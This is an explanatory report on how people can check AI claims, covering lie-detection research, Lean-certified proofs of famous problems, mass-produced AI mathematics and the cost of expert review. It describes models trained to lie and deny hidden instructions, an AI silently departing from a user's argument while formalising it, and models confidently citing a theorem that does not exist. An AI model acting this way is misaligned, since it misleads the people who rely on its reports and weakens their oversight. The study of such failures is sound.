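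Belief is hard to establish even when people know the right answer. Hopkins and colleagues had another AI review their labels with all the available evidence, and about a quarter of the labels changed. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, reports that for many models trained to lie, researchers could not show that the model believed the opposite of what it said, which makes earlier results on lie detection hard to interpret. The accompanying post of the same name gives the example of a model trained to claim the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. It might instead have come to believe the sky is green, or be repeating the words as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues built 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could verify, so that others can test detectors on real lies.

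One reply is that researchers can create the gap in knowledge on purpose. Wang and colleagues trained a model to follow instructions in a simple code and then deny having any instructions. Someone who couldn't read the code could not tell that the model was lying, but the researchers knew what the instructions meant and could score each method for detecting the lie. If a method succeeded in many such tests, people would have some reason to trust it on questions beyond human expertise, though they would still be assuming that it works the same way there.

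Christiano and colleagues hoped to avoid this assumption by finding a training method for which nobody could think of a counterexample, so that people could rely on an argument as well as tests. In 2021 they were optimistic that within a year they would make significant progress towards a solution, or at least understand clearly why the problem was hard. More than four years later, Canavan and colleagues found no technique that reliably did well on any of their three challenges, and they did not test an AI that deliberately interferes with the technique.

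## What a machine-checked proof establishes

Mathematics is the strongest example for people who think that outsiders will still be able to check an AI's claims about the world, because a computer can check every step of a proof and nobody has to wait for an outcome. Since September 2026, AI companies have announced solutions to several famous problems, with written proofs that hardly anyone can follow and certificates that a computer accepts. How much a certificate establishes depends on exactly what the computer checked.

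### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. *Formalisation* is the translation of ordinary mathematics into a language of this kind.

Lean's library defines a number m as even if there is a number r such that m = r + r. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone writes the two numbers as a + a and b + b, offers a + b as the r for their sum, and shows that the sum equals (a + b) + (a + b). Lean checks that each step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems or the rules of logic. If a step doesn't follow, the code fails to compile.

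Lean users rarely write out every step of a proof. They call routines that search for proofs, such as one that handles algebraic identities. These routines are complicated and may have bugs, but each has to produce a proof in Lean's basic language, which a small program called the *kernel* then checks. The kernel applies the same rules to a proof an AI writes in Lean, however the AI found it.

### What people still have to trust

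The kernel could have a bug that makes it accept an invalid proof. People can reduce this risk by checking the proof with a second kernel that someone else wrote.

Anyone relying on a Lean proof also has to accept its axioms, the assumptions that Lean uses without proof. Most work relies on three standard ones, but users can add more, and a user who adds the theorem itself as an axiom can "prove" it in one line. Writing "sorry" in place of a step has a similar effect, because Lean accepts the step with only a warning. Both are easy to catch, since Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on and show whether its proof uses "sorry".

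Mistakes in definitions are harder to catch. Suppose someone defined a number m as even if m = r for some number r. Every number would then count as even, and Lean would still accept a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even.

The statement of the theorem can also be wrong. Suppose a theorem is about all numbers greater than 0 and less than 1, but someone reverses both conditions and writes "less than 0 and greater than 1". No such numbers exist, so anything the theorem claims about them is true, and the proof is trivial. If a mistake makes the statement false, no proof will compile and people will notice. Mistakes go unnoticed when they leave the statement true, often making it easier to prove than the one the author meant. An AI that keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it may well end up with such a mistake.

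Someone still has to compare the formal statement, and the definitions it uses, with what the mathematicians meant. This is usually much less work than reading the proof. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI published ten results by an early version of its Astra model, which also formalised each argument. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, an accompanying file lists the 12 main theorems with the axioms each one uses, so a reader who wants to check the translation has 12 statements to read rather than 249 pages. The file listed the review status as "agent-reviewed", and peer review had not yet begun.

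### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether the speed of a smooth flow can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that it can. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches out, and its speed grows without limit although its energy stays finite.

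A group of AI agents, with about 10,000 working at once, found the proof in 88 hours. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean and verifying it. OpenAI published the Lean code and a 166-page written proof.

A proof of any one of four statements, A to D, would settle the prize problem. Under A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. Under C and D, which allow a force, a flow can break down. OpenAI claims C and D, which leaves open whether a fluid can break down with no force acting on it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* summed up the result as showing that the equations "can sometimes 'blow up'". This is accurate but omits the force, which a formal version of statement C has to mention.

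Mathematicians quickly came to believe the result. On the day of the announcement, Howlett wrote in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that the Lean certificate "all but guarantees its correctness". Two days later, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) said more cautiously that the problem "may finally have been resolved". By 22 September, Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, had told NPR that the code had compiled as expected and that the community seemed to agree the proof was correct (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

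But they learned little from it. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Gómez-Serrano complained that the text doesn't show which parts are important and which are routine. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on the problem with a mathematician at Anthropic, called it "a terribly written paper". He had hoped that a deeper understanding of the equations would give researchers new tools for studying complicated flows. As with the network that could tell men's eyes from women's, people could check the conclusion but couldn't follow the reasoning.

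### A different proof of the same theorem

The Lean code and the 166 written pages were supposed to contain the same proof. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared parts of the two and found differences. They accept that the Lean code proves the theorem and do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that the code gives no assurance that the written proof is right.

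They begin with a small example. Let

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1.

The theorem is that p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. A user gave GPT-6 Astra a "proof" that relies on this factorisation:

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)².

The factorisation is wrong. At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1, but the right-hand side equals −1. The "proof" goes on to claim that both factors are at least 0 for all the values of x in question, which is also wrong, because x − 1 is negative when x is less than 1. The correct factorisation is

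p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1).

Now the theorem follows easily, since a square is never negative and x + 1 is at least 0 when x ≥ −1.

The user asked the AI to write the argument as a Lean proof that compiles. The AI corrected the factorisation without being asked and returned a correct proof. A user who took the Lean code as a check on the original argument would wrongly conclude that the argument was sound.

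Lean has checked the theorem, which is a claim about the world, but it has not checked that the code translates the user's argument, which is a claim about the AI's own work.

Bastounis and colleagues explain why AI systems produce such mismatches. A system starts with a theorem that someone has already translated correctly into Lean and a written proof that may be wrong. It writes code, runs Lean, and revises the code until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this procedure tests whether the code still follows the written proof. If the written proof contains an error, the system can succeed only by departing from it. The system may also depart from a correct proof, as in a second example, where the AI received a valid proof about matrices and returned a different, shorter one.

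#### Derivatives and pressure

The first mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof is in an estimate for a function that solves a simple differential equation. If F is a smooth function on a two-dimensional surface, the operation N takes its derivative in a fixed direction, and N⁻¹ undoes this. The proof needs a limit on how large N⁻¹F and its derivatives can get. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest size that G or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. The two versions are:

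- Written proof: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

C and K are constants that may depend on m but not on F. Controlling m derivatives of the result requires controlling m + 4 derivatives of F in the written version and m + 5 in the Lean version. The Lean version is weaker because it assumes more to reach the same conclusion.

The written proof gets the number four by breaking F into waves, one for each point k of a square grid. If F has m + 4 well-behaved derivatives, the wave at distance r from the centre is at most about 1/rᵐ⁺⁴ in size. Taking m derivatives multiplies this by rᵐ, and undoing N multiplies it by at most another r, so the result is at most about 1/r³. The number of grid points at distance r is roughly proportional to r, so together they contribute at most about r × 1/r³ = 1/r², and the sum over all distances is finite. With only m + 3 derivatives, the bound would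 be about 1/r, and its sum would be infinite.

This calculation supports the written estimate, but a person has to check it because Lean has confirmed only the version with five. The mismatch does not invalidate the formal proof, which reached the theorem with the weaker estimate. Bastounis and colleagues found the same extra derivative in several other places in the code.

The second mismatch is more fundamental. As part of showing that two supposed solutions are the same, the written proof limits the effect of pressure on the difference between them. This limit depends on the size of the difference in a region. The limit in the Lean code also depends on how steeply the difference changes from point to point, and it does not imply the written limit. To establish its limit, the written proof cites a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform, while the Lean proof instead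 uses an easier fact about the same operation.

When Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra their concern about each passage, it described the mismatch in a little over three minutes. They write that confirming such cases by hand was delicate and very time-consuming. This fits the argument that a second AI can help a human judge by pointing to a specific fault, although the researchers had to tell GPT-6 Astra which passages to examine.

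According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem. OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, which is plausible because one model found the proof and another formalised it. If so, a computer has checked only one of them, and people still need to check the other by reading it. As late as November, the Russian newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, in *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026), counted six of the seven prize problems, including Navier–Stokes, as unsolved. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

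### Why faithful translation is hard

A *faithful translation* keeps the meaning of the original text. Bastounis and colleagues argue that no AI can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text, and they prove a theorem that supports this.

A textbook might pick an equation containing n and define n as the smallest natural number for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. It might then define r = 1/(n + 1) and remark that obviously (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if such an n exists. For the equation x + y = n, none does, because x = n and y = 0 is a solution for every n.

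A translation can hide this gap. Lean's library has a function that returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. An AI that uses this function gets n = 0 and therefore r = 1. Lean accepts the identity because (1 + 1)² = 1 + 2 + 1, even though the book's r doesn't exist.

A formaliser that never made this mistake, and never refused a sound text, would have to work out for every equation whether there is an n for which it has no solution. The theorem shows that no algorithm can do this for all equations with nine or more unknowns besides n. Such equations can imitate any computer program, so deciding whether one has a solution is as hard as the halting problem. Deciding whether such an n exists is harder still. With an oracle that could tell whether any program halts, a searcher could test n = 0, then n = 1, and so on. She would eventually find an n with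 no solution if there were one, but otherwise she would go on testing for ever and never be sure. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no method using the oracle can settle every case, and that more elaborate definitions lead to questions at every higher level of difficulty.

This obstacle rules out a formaliser that gives the right verdict on every possible text, but it doesn't show that any particular paper can't be translated. An AI could refuse to translate a definition until someone proves that the defined object exists. It would then reject some sound texts, but it wouldn't treat an undefined number as if it existed. Mathematicians normally supply such proofs anyway.

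The record of current systems is more worrying than the theorem. In the spring of 2026, as Bastounis and colleagues recount, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements for one book, but a user who went through them reported that he couldn't find one without a fatal error. Meta had relied mainly on other AIs to check that the translations were faithful. Experts in the Lean community caught these mistakes quickly, but they may find it harder with the largest projects, such as Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, which runs to 13 million lines.

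To know that a single famous theorem is true, people need a faithful translation into code only of its statement and definitions. They don't have to read the rest of the code. They need a faithful translation of the whole proof if they want to trust the written version, learn from it, or use one of its intermediate results elsewhere.

### Yang–Mills theory

OpenAI's second announcement about a prize problem, on 26 October, concerned Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework that physicists use for electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces. The theory's predictions match experiments extremely well, but mathematicians have never shown that it makes sense without approximations. The prize requires a proof that the theory exists and that it has a *mass gap*, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. OpenAI claimed to have proved only that the theory exists.

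The written proof has 1,147 pages. OpenAI gave it to a committee of five physicists. Троицкий вариант — Наука lists them as Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov, Nikita Nekrasov and David Gross, a Nobel laureate who leads the group. Jaffe co-founded the Clay Institute. The committee at first kept the proof private because its members wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it, Hindustan Times reports.

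On 10 November they said they were satisfied and published the Lean code, which is about a million lines long. They had not followed the whole argument. According to Mint, they checked that the formal statement matched the problem, and wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147 pages. The committee has since also released the written proof.

Five people vouched for an argument that none of them claimed to understand in full. They had good reason to, because a computer had checked the steps and they had checked the statement, so they didn't have to trust OpenAI or its model. But if they were wrong about the statement, a million lines of correct code would not establish the result they vouched for.

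The Yang–Mills problem is unusually hard to state precisely. In the Navier–Stokes problem the equations are given, and the question is how their solutions behave. The Yang–Mills problem requires mathematicians to construct a theory, and they have several sets of axioms for what counts as one, so what "the theory exists" means depends a good deal on which set they choose. Douglas had already met this difficulty in *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, March 2026), which used Lean to construct the simplest quantum field theory, in which particles don't interact, and to prove that it satisfies one set of axioms. A critical post, *Formalization of QFT?*, pointed out that a different set would have made the proof much easier, and argued that nearly all the work went into fitting the theory to one framework.

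Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, objects that OpenAI proved the wrong kind of existence. The official description of the problem, by Jaffe and Edward Witten, accepts what it calls weak existence only if other methods also establish properties of the theory, such as the mass gap and the axioms. To construct the theory, mathematicians define it on a grid of points, where everything is finite, and then make the grid finer and larger without end. They have to show that the results approach a limit. A weak argument shows only that the results stay within bounds, which guarantees that they approach a limit for some selection of the grids.

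A sequence of numbers illustrates the difference:

0.1, 0.9, 0.01, 0.99, 0.001, 0.999, …

All of these numbers lie between 0 and 1, so a standard theorem guarantees that some selection from the sequence approaches a limit. Here one selection approaches 0 and another approaches 1. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't justify calling either number *the* limit of the sequence.

HeadTopics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reports that the paper accompanying the proof acknowledges that it does not prove a mass gap, or that the limit is unique as the theory's space becomes infinitely large. The committee still judged that the proof meets the existence part of the problem. Its assessments mostly compare the Lean statement with the claims in the written text, and they don't resolve the disagreement over whether the properties OpenAI did prove are enough to avoid the exclusion.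 Lean can't settle this because the prize rules are in English, but experts can do so by reading the statement, without going through the million lines.

Witten, who helped write those rules, told Mint that the result is a "very important milestone". He thinks it is unlikely to change how physicists work, and guesses that a proof of the mass gap is still far off. The committee has also released material on two other theories that OpenAI claims to have constructed, one of which describes quarks and gluons, but it has not finished assessing them.

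Other famous problems leave less room for such disputes. In late November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis is that every input at which the zeta function equals zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part ½. Alpöge says that he and Claude have formalised the argument without assumptions, and the blogger thezvi writes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean community has verified it. If so, few people will argue about whether the formal statement is the right one, because the hypothesis fits in one line.

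### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

OpenAI also announced on 26 October that its model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is about logic problems like the x and y example used earlier to illustrate certificates, with up to three variables in each condition. Some known methods are faster than trying all 2ⁿ choices for n variables, but their running time still grows exponentially. The hypothesis holds that exponential growth is unavoidable, meaning that for some number c greater than 1, every method needs at least cⁿ steps on the hardest problems. Hundreds of research papers rely on it to argue that other problems are hard too.

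The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* quotes OpenAI as saying that its system proved the exponential time hypothesis false, "a result that was subsequently verified in Lean". The written paper and the Lean version both give an upper limit on how long a new algorithm takes. The limit in Lean is higher, so the Lean version establishes slightly less than the paper. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean limit is still low enough to refute the hypothesis.

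As an invented example, suppose the paper claimed that the algorithm needs at most 2 to the power √n steps, and Lean confirmed only 2 to the power n⁰·⁹. For a million variables, the exponent would be 1,000 in the paper and about 250,000 in Lean, compared with 1,000,000 for trying every choice. Lean's limit would be far higher than the paper's, but n⁰·⁹ becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n as n grows. The algorithm would therefore eventually take fewer than cⁿ steps for every c greater than 1, and the hypothesis would be false either way. Readers who wanted to use the stronger limit would have to check the paper.

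Stefan Szeider independently examined the Lean statement in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that it correctly states the intended result with the weaker limit. He leaves open whether the proof is right. He also calculated how large a problem must be before the algorithm does better than trying every choice. Even the faster of its two versions needs a problem with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the separate conditions in the problem), while the observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

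On any problem that fits into a computer, the new algorithm does what the old one did, so people can't confirm the speed-up by running the program, as they usually could. The claim that it is faster therefore rests entirely on the proof.

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who formulated the Exponential Time Hypothesis, are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the model found the proof on 16 October and that OpenAI verified it in Lean the next day. The three organisers warned that their involvement should not count as certification, and they asked OpenAI for all of its raw data, which it agreed to publish. Enter.co adds that a mechanical check does not replace a reading by specialists. Such a reading is certainly needed to understand the algorithm, but the Lean proof would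 be enough on its own to show that the hypothesis is false, provided that the formal statement is right, as Szeider finds, and that outsiders can compile the code with no extra axioms.

Anthropic has since announced its own disproof. The review had produced no public verdict by early December. A news report on 7 November was titled *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026), and on 3 December Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* still described both results as claims. Siggy, a physicist, did not wait for a verdict and outlined the argument for general readers in a late November blog post, *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026).

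The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reports that Impagliazzo would have preferred a human to find the proof and explain the thinking behind it, and that he worries people may be left mainly to verify what AI discovers.

### Results that the certificate leaves out

A Lean certificate may cover only part of a paper. On 24 November OpenAI published a long preprint claiming that two square matrices (tables of numbers) with n rows can be multiplied in about n²·²⁵ steps. The schoolbook method takes about n³. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that the Lean code covers part of this result.

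While reading the preprint, Ryan Williams and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed that one of its intermediate steps would solve a problem open since the early 1970s. The problem asks how many basic logical operations a circuit needs to tell whether a list contains duplicates. Earlier results had established only that the number grows at least in proportion to the length of the list. The preprint appears to prove that it grows faster. OpenAI hadn't announced this, and Zamir thinks it's unclear whether anyone at the company had noticed.

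Nobody has fully verified that step in Lean. A separate preprint of 4 December sets out the result, but it has not been peer reviewed either. To check the step, specialists have to reconstruct it from a text that Zamir describes as long and hard to follow, or someone has to formalise it.

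## Research papers and code produced faster than people can review them

Specialists may eventually reconstruct one unformalised step in one preprint, but on 6 October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of papers for them to check, all by an unreleased model. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, counts 722 manuscripts in 372 families. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, a family can include a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs.

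One AI-generated manuscript contains a 199-page purported proof that the Riemann zeta function is never zero when the real part of its input is above 7/8, a weaker form of the Riemann Hypothesis. The proof comes with a Lean certificate, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that the formal statement is only nine lines long. A number theorist can compare that statement with the theorem fairly quickly.

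Most of the main results in OpenAI's release have no Lean formalisation. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports the repository's figure of about 42% for those that do. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that about half of the results were released without full verification. At 42%, and counting one main result per family, about 216 families have no complete certificate, so people have to read those papers or take them on trust.

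OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. Most results came from one fixed procedure and used, on average, as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the prompt, in which OpenAI told the model that even if a problem was open, "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution". OpenAI then published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The company claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 families, or about 234, which is roughly 6% of the problems posed.

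Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the model's failed attempts at proofs too. People need them to judge the model by its record. If the model usually reported that it had no proof when it failed, its claims deserve far more trust than if it wrote thousands of wrong proofs and OpenAI filtered most of them out.

### Why three withdrawals give no error rate

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the error invalidated a central argument in one paper and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting claims, clarifying assumptions and fixing an outdated citation. The three withdrawn papers had no Lean proofs, according to thezvi. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI credits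 an internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae credits experts.

The withdrawals establish only that at least three of the 722 papers, or 0.4%, were fatally wrong when OpenAI published them. To calculate the model's error rate, people would need to know how many papers anyone had checked thoroughly by 7 October. If reviewers had checked 30 papers and found three of them fatally wrong, the rate among those would be 10%. All three withdrawals also stem from one wrong sign, so they aren't separate failures. The 722 include papers whose main result Lean had accepted, and those papers don't show how often the model is wrong when Lean hasn't checked its work.

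Alex Townsend of Cornell University was not surprised that an error had spread from one manuscript to others, and thinks OpenAI should have announced the papers verified in Lean first. Other papers in the release depend on each other in the same way. One is a 62-page proof that no algorithm can determine, for every equation of a certain type, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that it relies on two new results from the same release that nobody had confirmed. If each of the three papers had an independent 10% chance of containing a fatal error, the whole argument would have a 73% chance of being sound.

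If specialists checked the main proofs of a random sample of 60 of the 216 or so uncertified families and found no fatal errors, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of such proofs had a fatal error they could recognise. But checking 60 papers would take a great deal of expert time.

People have mostly read what falls within their own field. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, went through 30 of the manuscripts on number theory. He told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one was formally verified. The overall share is 42%, so certificates may be rarer in some fields than in others. But he didn't choose the manuscripts at random, and he didn't report how many of the proofs were right. Xie examined 38 families for new ideas and corrected some statements, assumptions and counts, but does not certify the proofs. Even the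 guide to the release, about 40 pages of abstracts, seemed overwhelming to Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut.

Mathematicians normally decide what to read partly by how it's written. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. That habit saves time when badly written papers also tend to have bad mathematics, but it works less well for a model that may write a correct proof as badly as a wrong one. Sutherland expects most of the papers to turn out correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

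### What the advisory group asked for

OpenAI had consulted an independent panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the group's recommendations, published on 29 September, urged AI companies to release mathematical results promptly, to disclose the model, prompts and computing used, and not to turn breakthroughs into marketing. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the group also asked for formal proofs as far as possible, and for mathematicians to be able to understand and verify results before other research relies on them.

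OpenAI followed this advice in part. It did not name the model, and it gave the average amount of computing used rather than a figure for each problem. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* described the breakthroughs as "confirmed by" the advisory group, but the group says its involvement doesn't validate the results.

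Details of prompts and computing help readers assess the claim that a single agent found most of the proofs in response to a single prompt. They don't help readers decide whether a proof is valid, which anyone with enough time can check. Only OpenAI can check how the model found the proofs, and Sutherland thinks people should treat the claim about the single agent as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work.

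At a meeting at the Royal Society in London in late October, mathematicians complained that AI companies were flooding the field with papers that people can barely understand. Buzzard said there that the companies were doing only one part of the job, according to the Hindustan Times.

### What expert review costs

First Proof, a project by research mathematicians to test AI on unpublished problems, gives a better idea of how often AI proofs are wrong and how much work it takes to find out. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted ten questions from their own research (*First Proof*, 2026). They had solved each one in about five pages or less but had never put the answers online, so no AI could have learned them. They kept the answers encrypted until 13 February and invited anyone to try the questions before then. Experts still had to judge each attempt, because a correct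 proof may look nothing like the original.

When the organisers tried the questions on AI systems, including GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deepthink, the systems confidently produced proofs for all ten. Only two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*.

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the same questions and posted its attempts on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that at least six had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI lowered the count to five because the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis had persuaded it that its proof for problem 2 was wrong. OpenAI's staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems chosen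 the best of several attempts. The organisers did not grade any submissions in this batch, so the count of five is OpenAI's own estimate, based on expert feedback.

For the next batch, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems and had 30 expert referees formally grade the 39 resulting solutions. Each solution got at least two reports from referees who didn't know which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Referees counted a mathematical error as minor if they would trust a competent mathematician to correct it without review. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system's solution passed.

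Some of the failures would have been hard to spot without expertise. For a problem by Larry Guth of MIT, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to one of Guth's papers, which contains no such theorem. For another problem, about a random process, the same model claimed a complete proof that relied on a published result. The result guarantees a certain property for almost every starting point, but the model applied it to every starting point. (Similarly, almost every number between 0 and 1 is irrational, but ½ is not.) Abouzaid and colleagues write that a non-expert would find this error subtle.

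ProofCouncil, a system that academics built around ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, solved the random-process problem with a new argument that all three referees rated essentially flawless. A layperson would have seen two confidently worded proofs of the same correct result and had no way to tell which was flawed.

Referees also noticed that the AI solutions tended to cover routine steps in meticulous detail but the hardest ones only briefly, sometimes with a vague appeal to "standard arguments". This makes spot-checking unreliable, because a reviewer who reads ten lines at random will mostly see the careful parts.

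ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $117 for all ten problems and took less than six hours on nine of them. The referees met for two days at Harvard to judge the work of the four systems. Their combined time came to as many as 60 working days, or about a day and a half for each solution, which could be at most 12 pages long. At that rate, refereeing 722 manuscripts would take about 1,100 working days, even if none were longer than 12 pages.

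Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy estimate that they spent four or five months on the problem they contributed, and referees assessed the AI solutions to it within days. These figures support Leike's claim that evaluating research is easier than producing it, as long as people do both. But when an AI produces the proof in an hour, checking takes longer than producing it, even though checking is still easier than discovery used to be.

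#### When a wrong answer costs points

In October, First Proof (2026) reported that AI had improved. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten new problems for $36, and ProofCouncil, which now used Astra, solved nine. Each problem was solved by at least one system. Citations were still unreliable, since referees found them adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions.

This batch also penalised wrong answers, to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), a paper on a system that its developers tried on the same problems, gives the scoring scale as −1 to 1, with 0 for an unsubmitted problem. If a correct solution scored 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting would raise a system's expected score only when its proof was more likely to be right than wrong.

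If an AI could reliably tell when its proofs were sound, reviewers could skip much of their work. Siege, an Anthropic system that runs on Claude Opus 5.5, withheld its solutions to five of ten problems. Three of the five it submitted counted as correct (60%), compared with 70% for Astra, which answered all ten. Ten problems are too few to rank the two systems, but the results give no sign that the answers Siege chose to submit were unusually reliable.

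### Letting AI do the reading

Since people can't read everything, they can have AI read first and point out possible errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI checker called OSVerify that found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's internal review had missed them all. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions still held after revision.

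In another case, a mathematician had an AI-assisted draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, which had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found an error they had all missed and suggested fixes for the three places it affected. How a checker searches for errors may matter as much as the strength of the model it uses. But OSVerify succeeded in these cases, so they don't show how many errors it misses.

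In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) inserted 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, so combining them helped considerably, even though their findings partly overlapped.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. An omission is harder to notice than a wrong number because the reviewer has to realise that the missing information should be there. An AI-written paper that leaves out an unfavourable experiment has the same kind of fault.

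Litvak did not measure false alarms, and the time an AI reviewer saves depends on how many it raises. If the systems raised 200 objections in catching the 93 errors, a person could sort through them in a reasonable time, but if they raised 5,000, it might be quicker to read the papers. It is also unclear whether AI reviewers would catch the errors AI authors make as well as they catch errors planted by a person.

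#### Research that needs judgement

A reviewer can show that a proof is wrong by pointing to a false step, but an experimental paper can be free of errors and still fail to answer its question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on experimental research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers judged the research and rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.

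The reviewers were unusually well placed to judge because they had already worked on the same questions. They may also have been hard on approaches that differed from their own, and two papers are a small sample. The harder problem is that reviewers like them exist only for questions people have already studied. If AI agents produced a thousand papers on new questions, reviewers would have to judge each paper largely from what the agents had written.

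### What passing tests show

People can check a program by running it, which they can't do with a paper. Programmers mainly use tests, each of which runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer.

Suppose an AI writes a function that identifies leap years by checking only whether the year is divisible by 4. The function passes tests for 2000, 2023, 2024 and 2028, but it is wrong about 2100, because a year that ends a century is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Passing those tests is evidence about other years only if someone has a separate reason to think the function treats all years alike. If the AI also writes the tests, it may leave out 2100 for the same reason it got the function wrong.

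Tests can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software. An AI changes the code, and tests check whether the change solves the problem. Human programmers had screened the problems, but in February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 that models often failed, and that at least 59.4% of those had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

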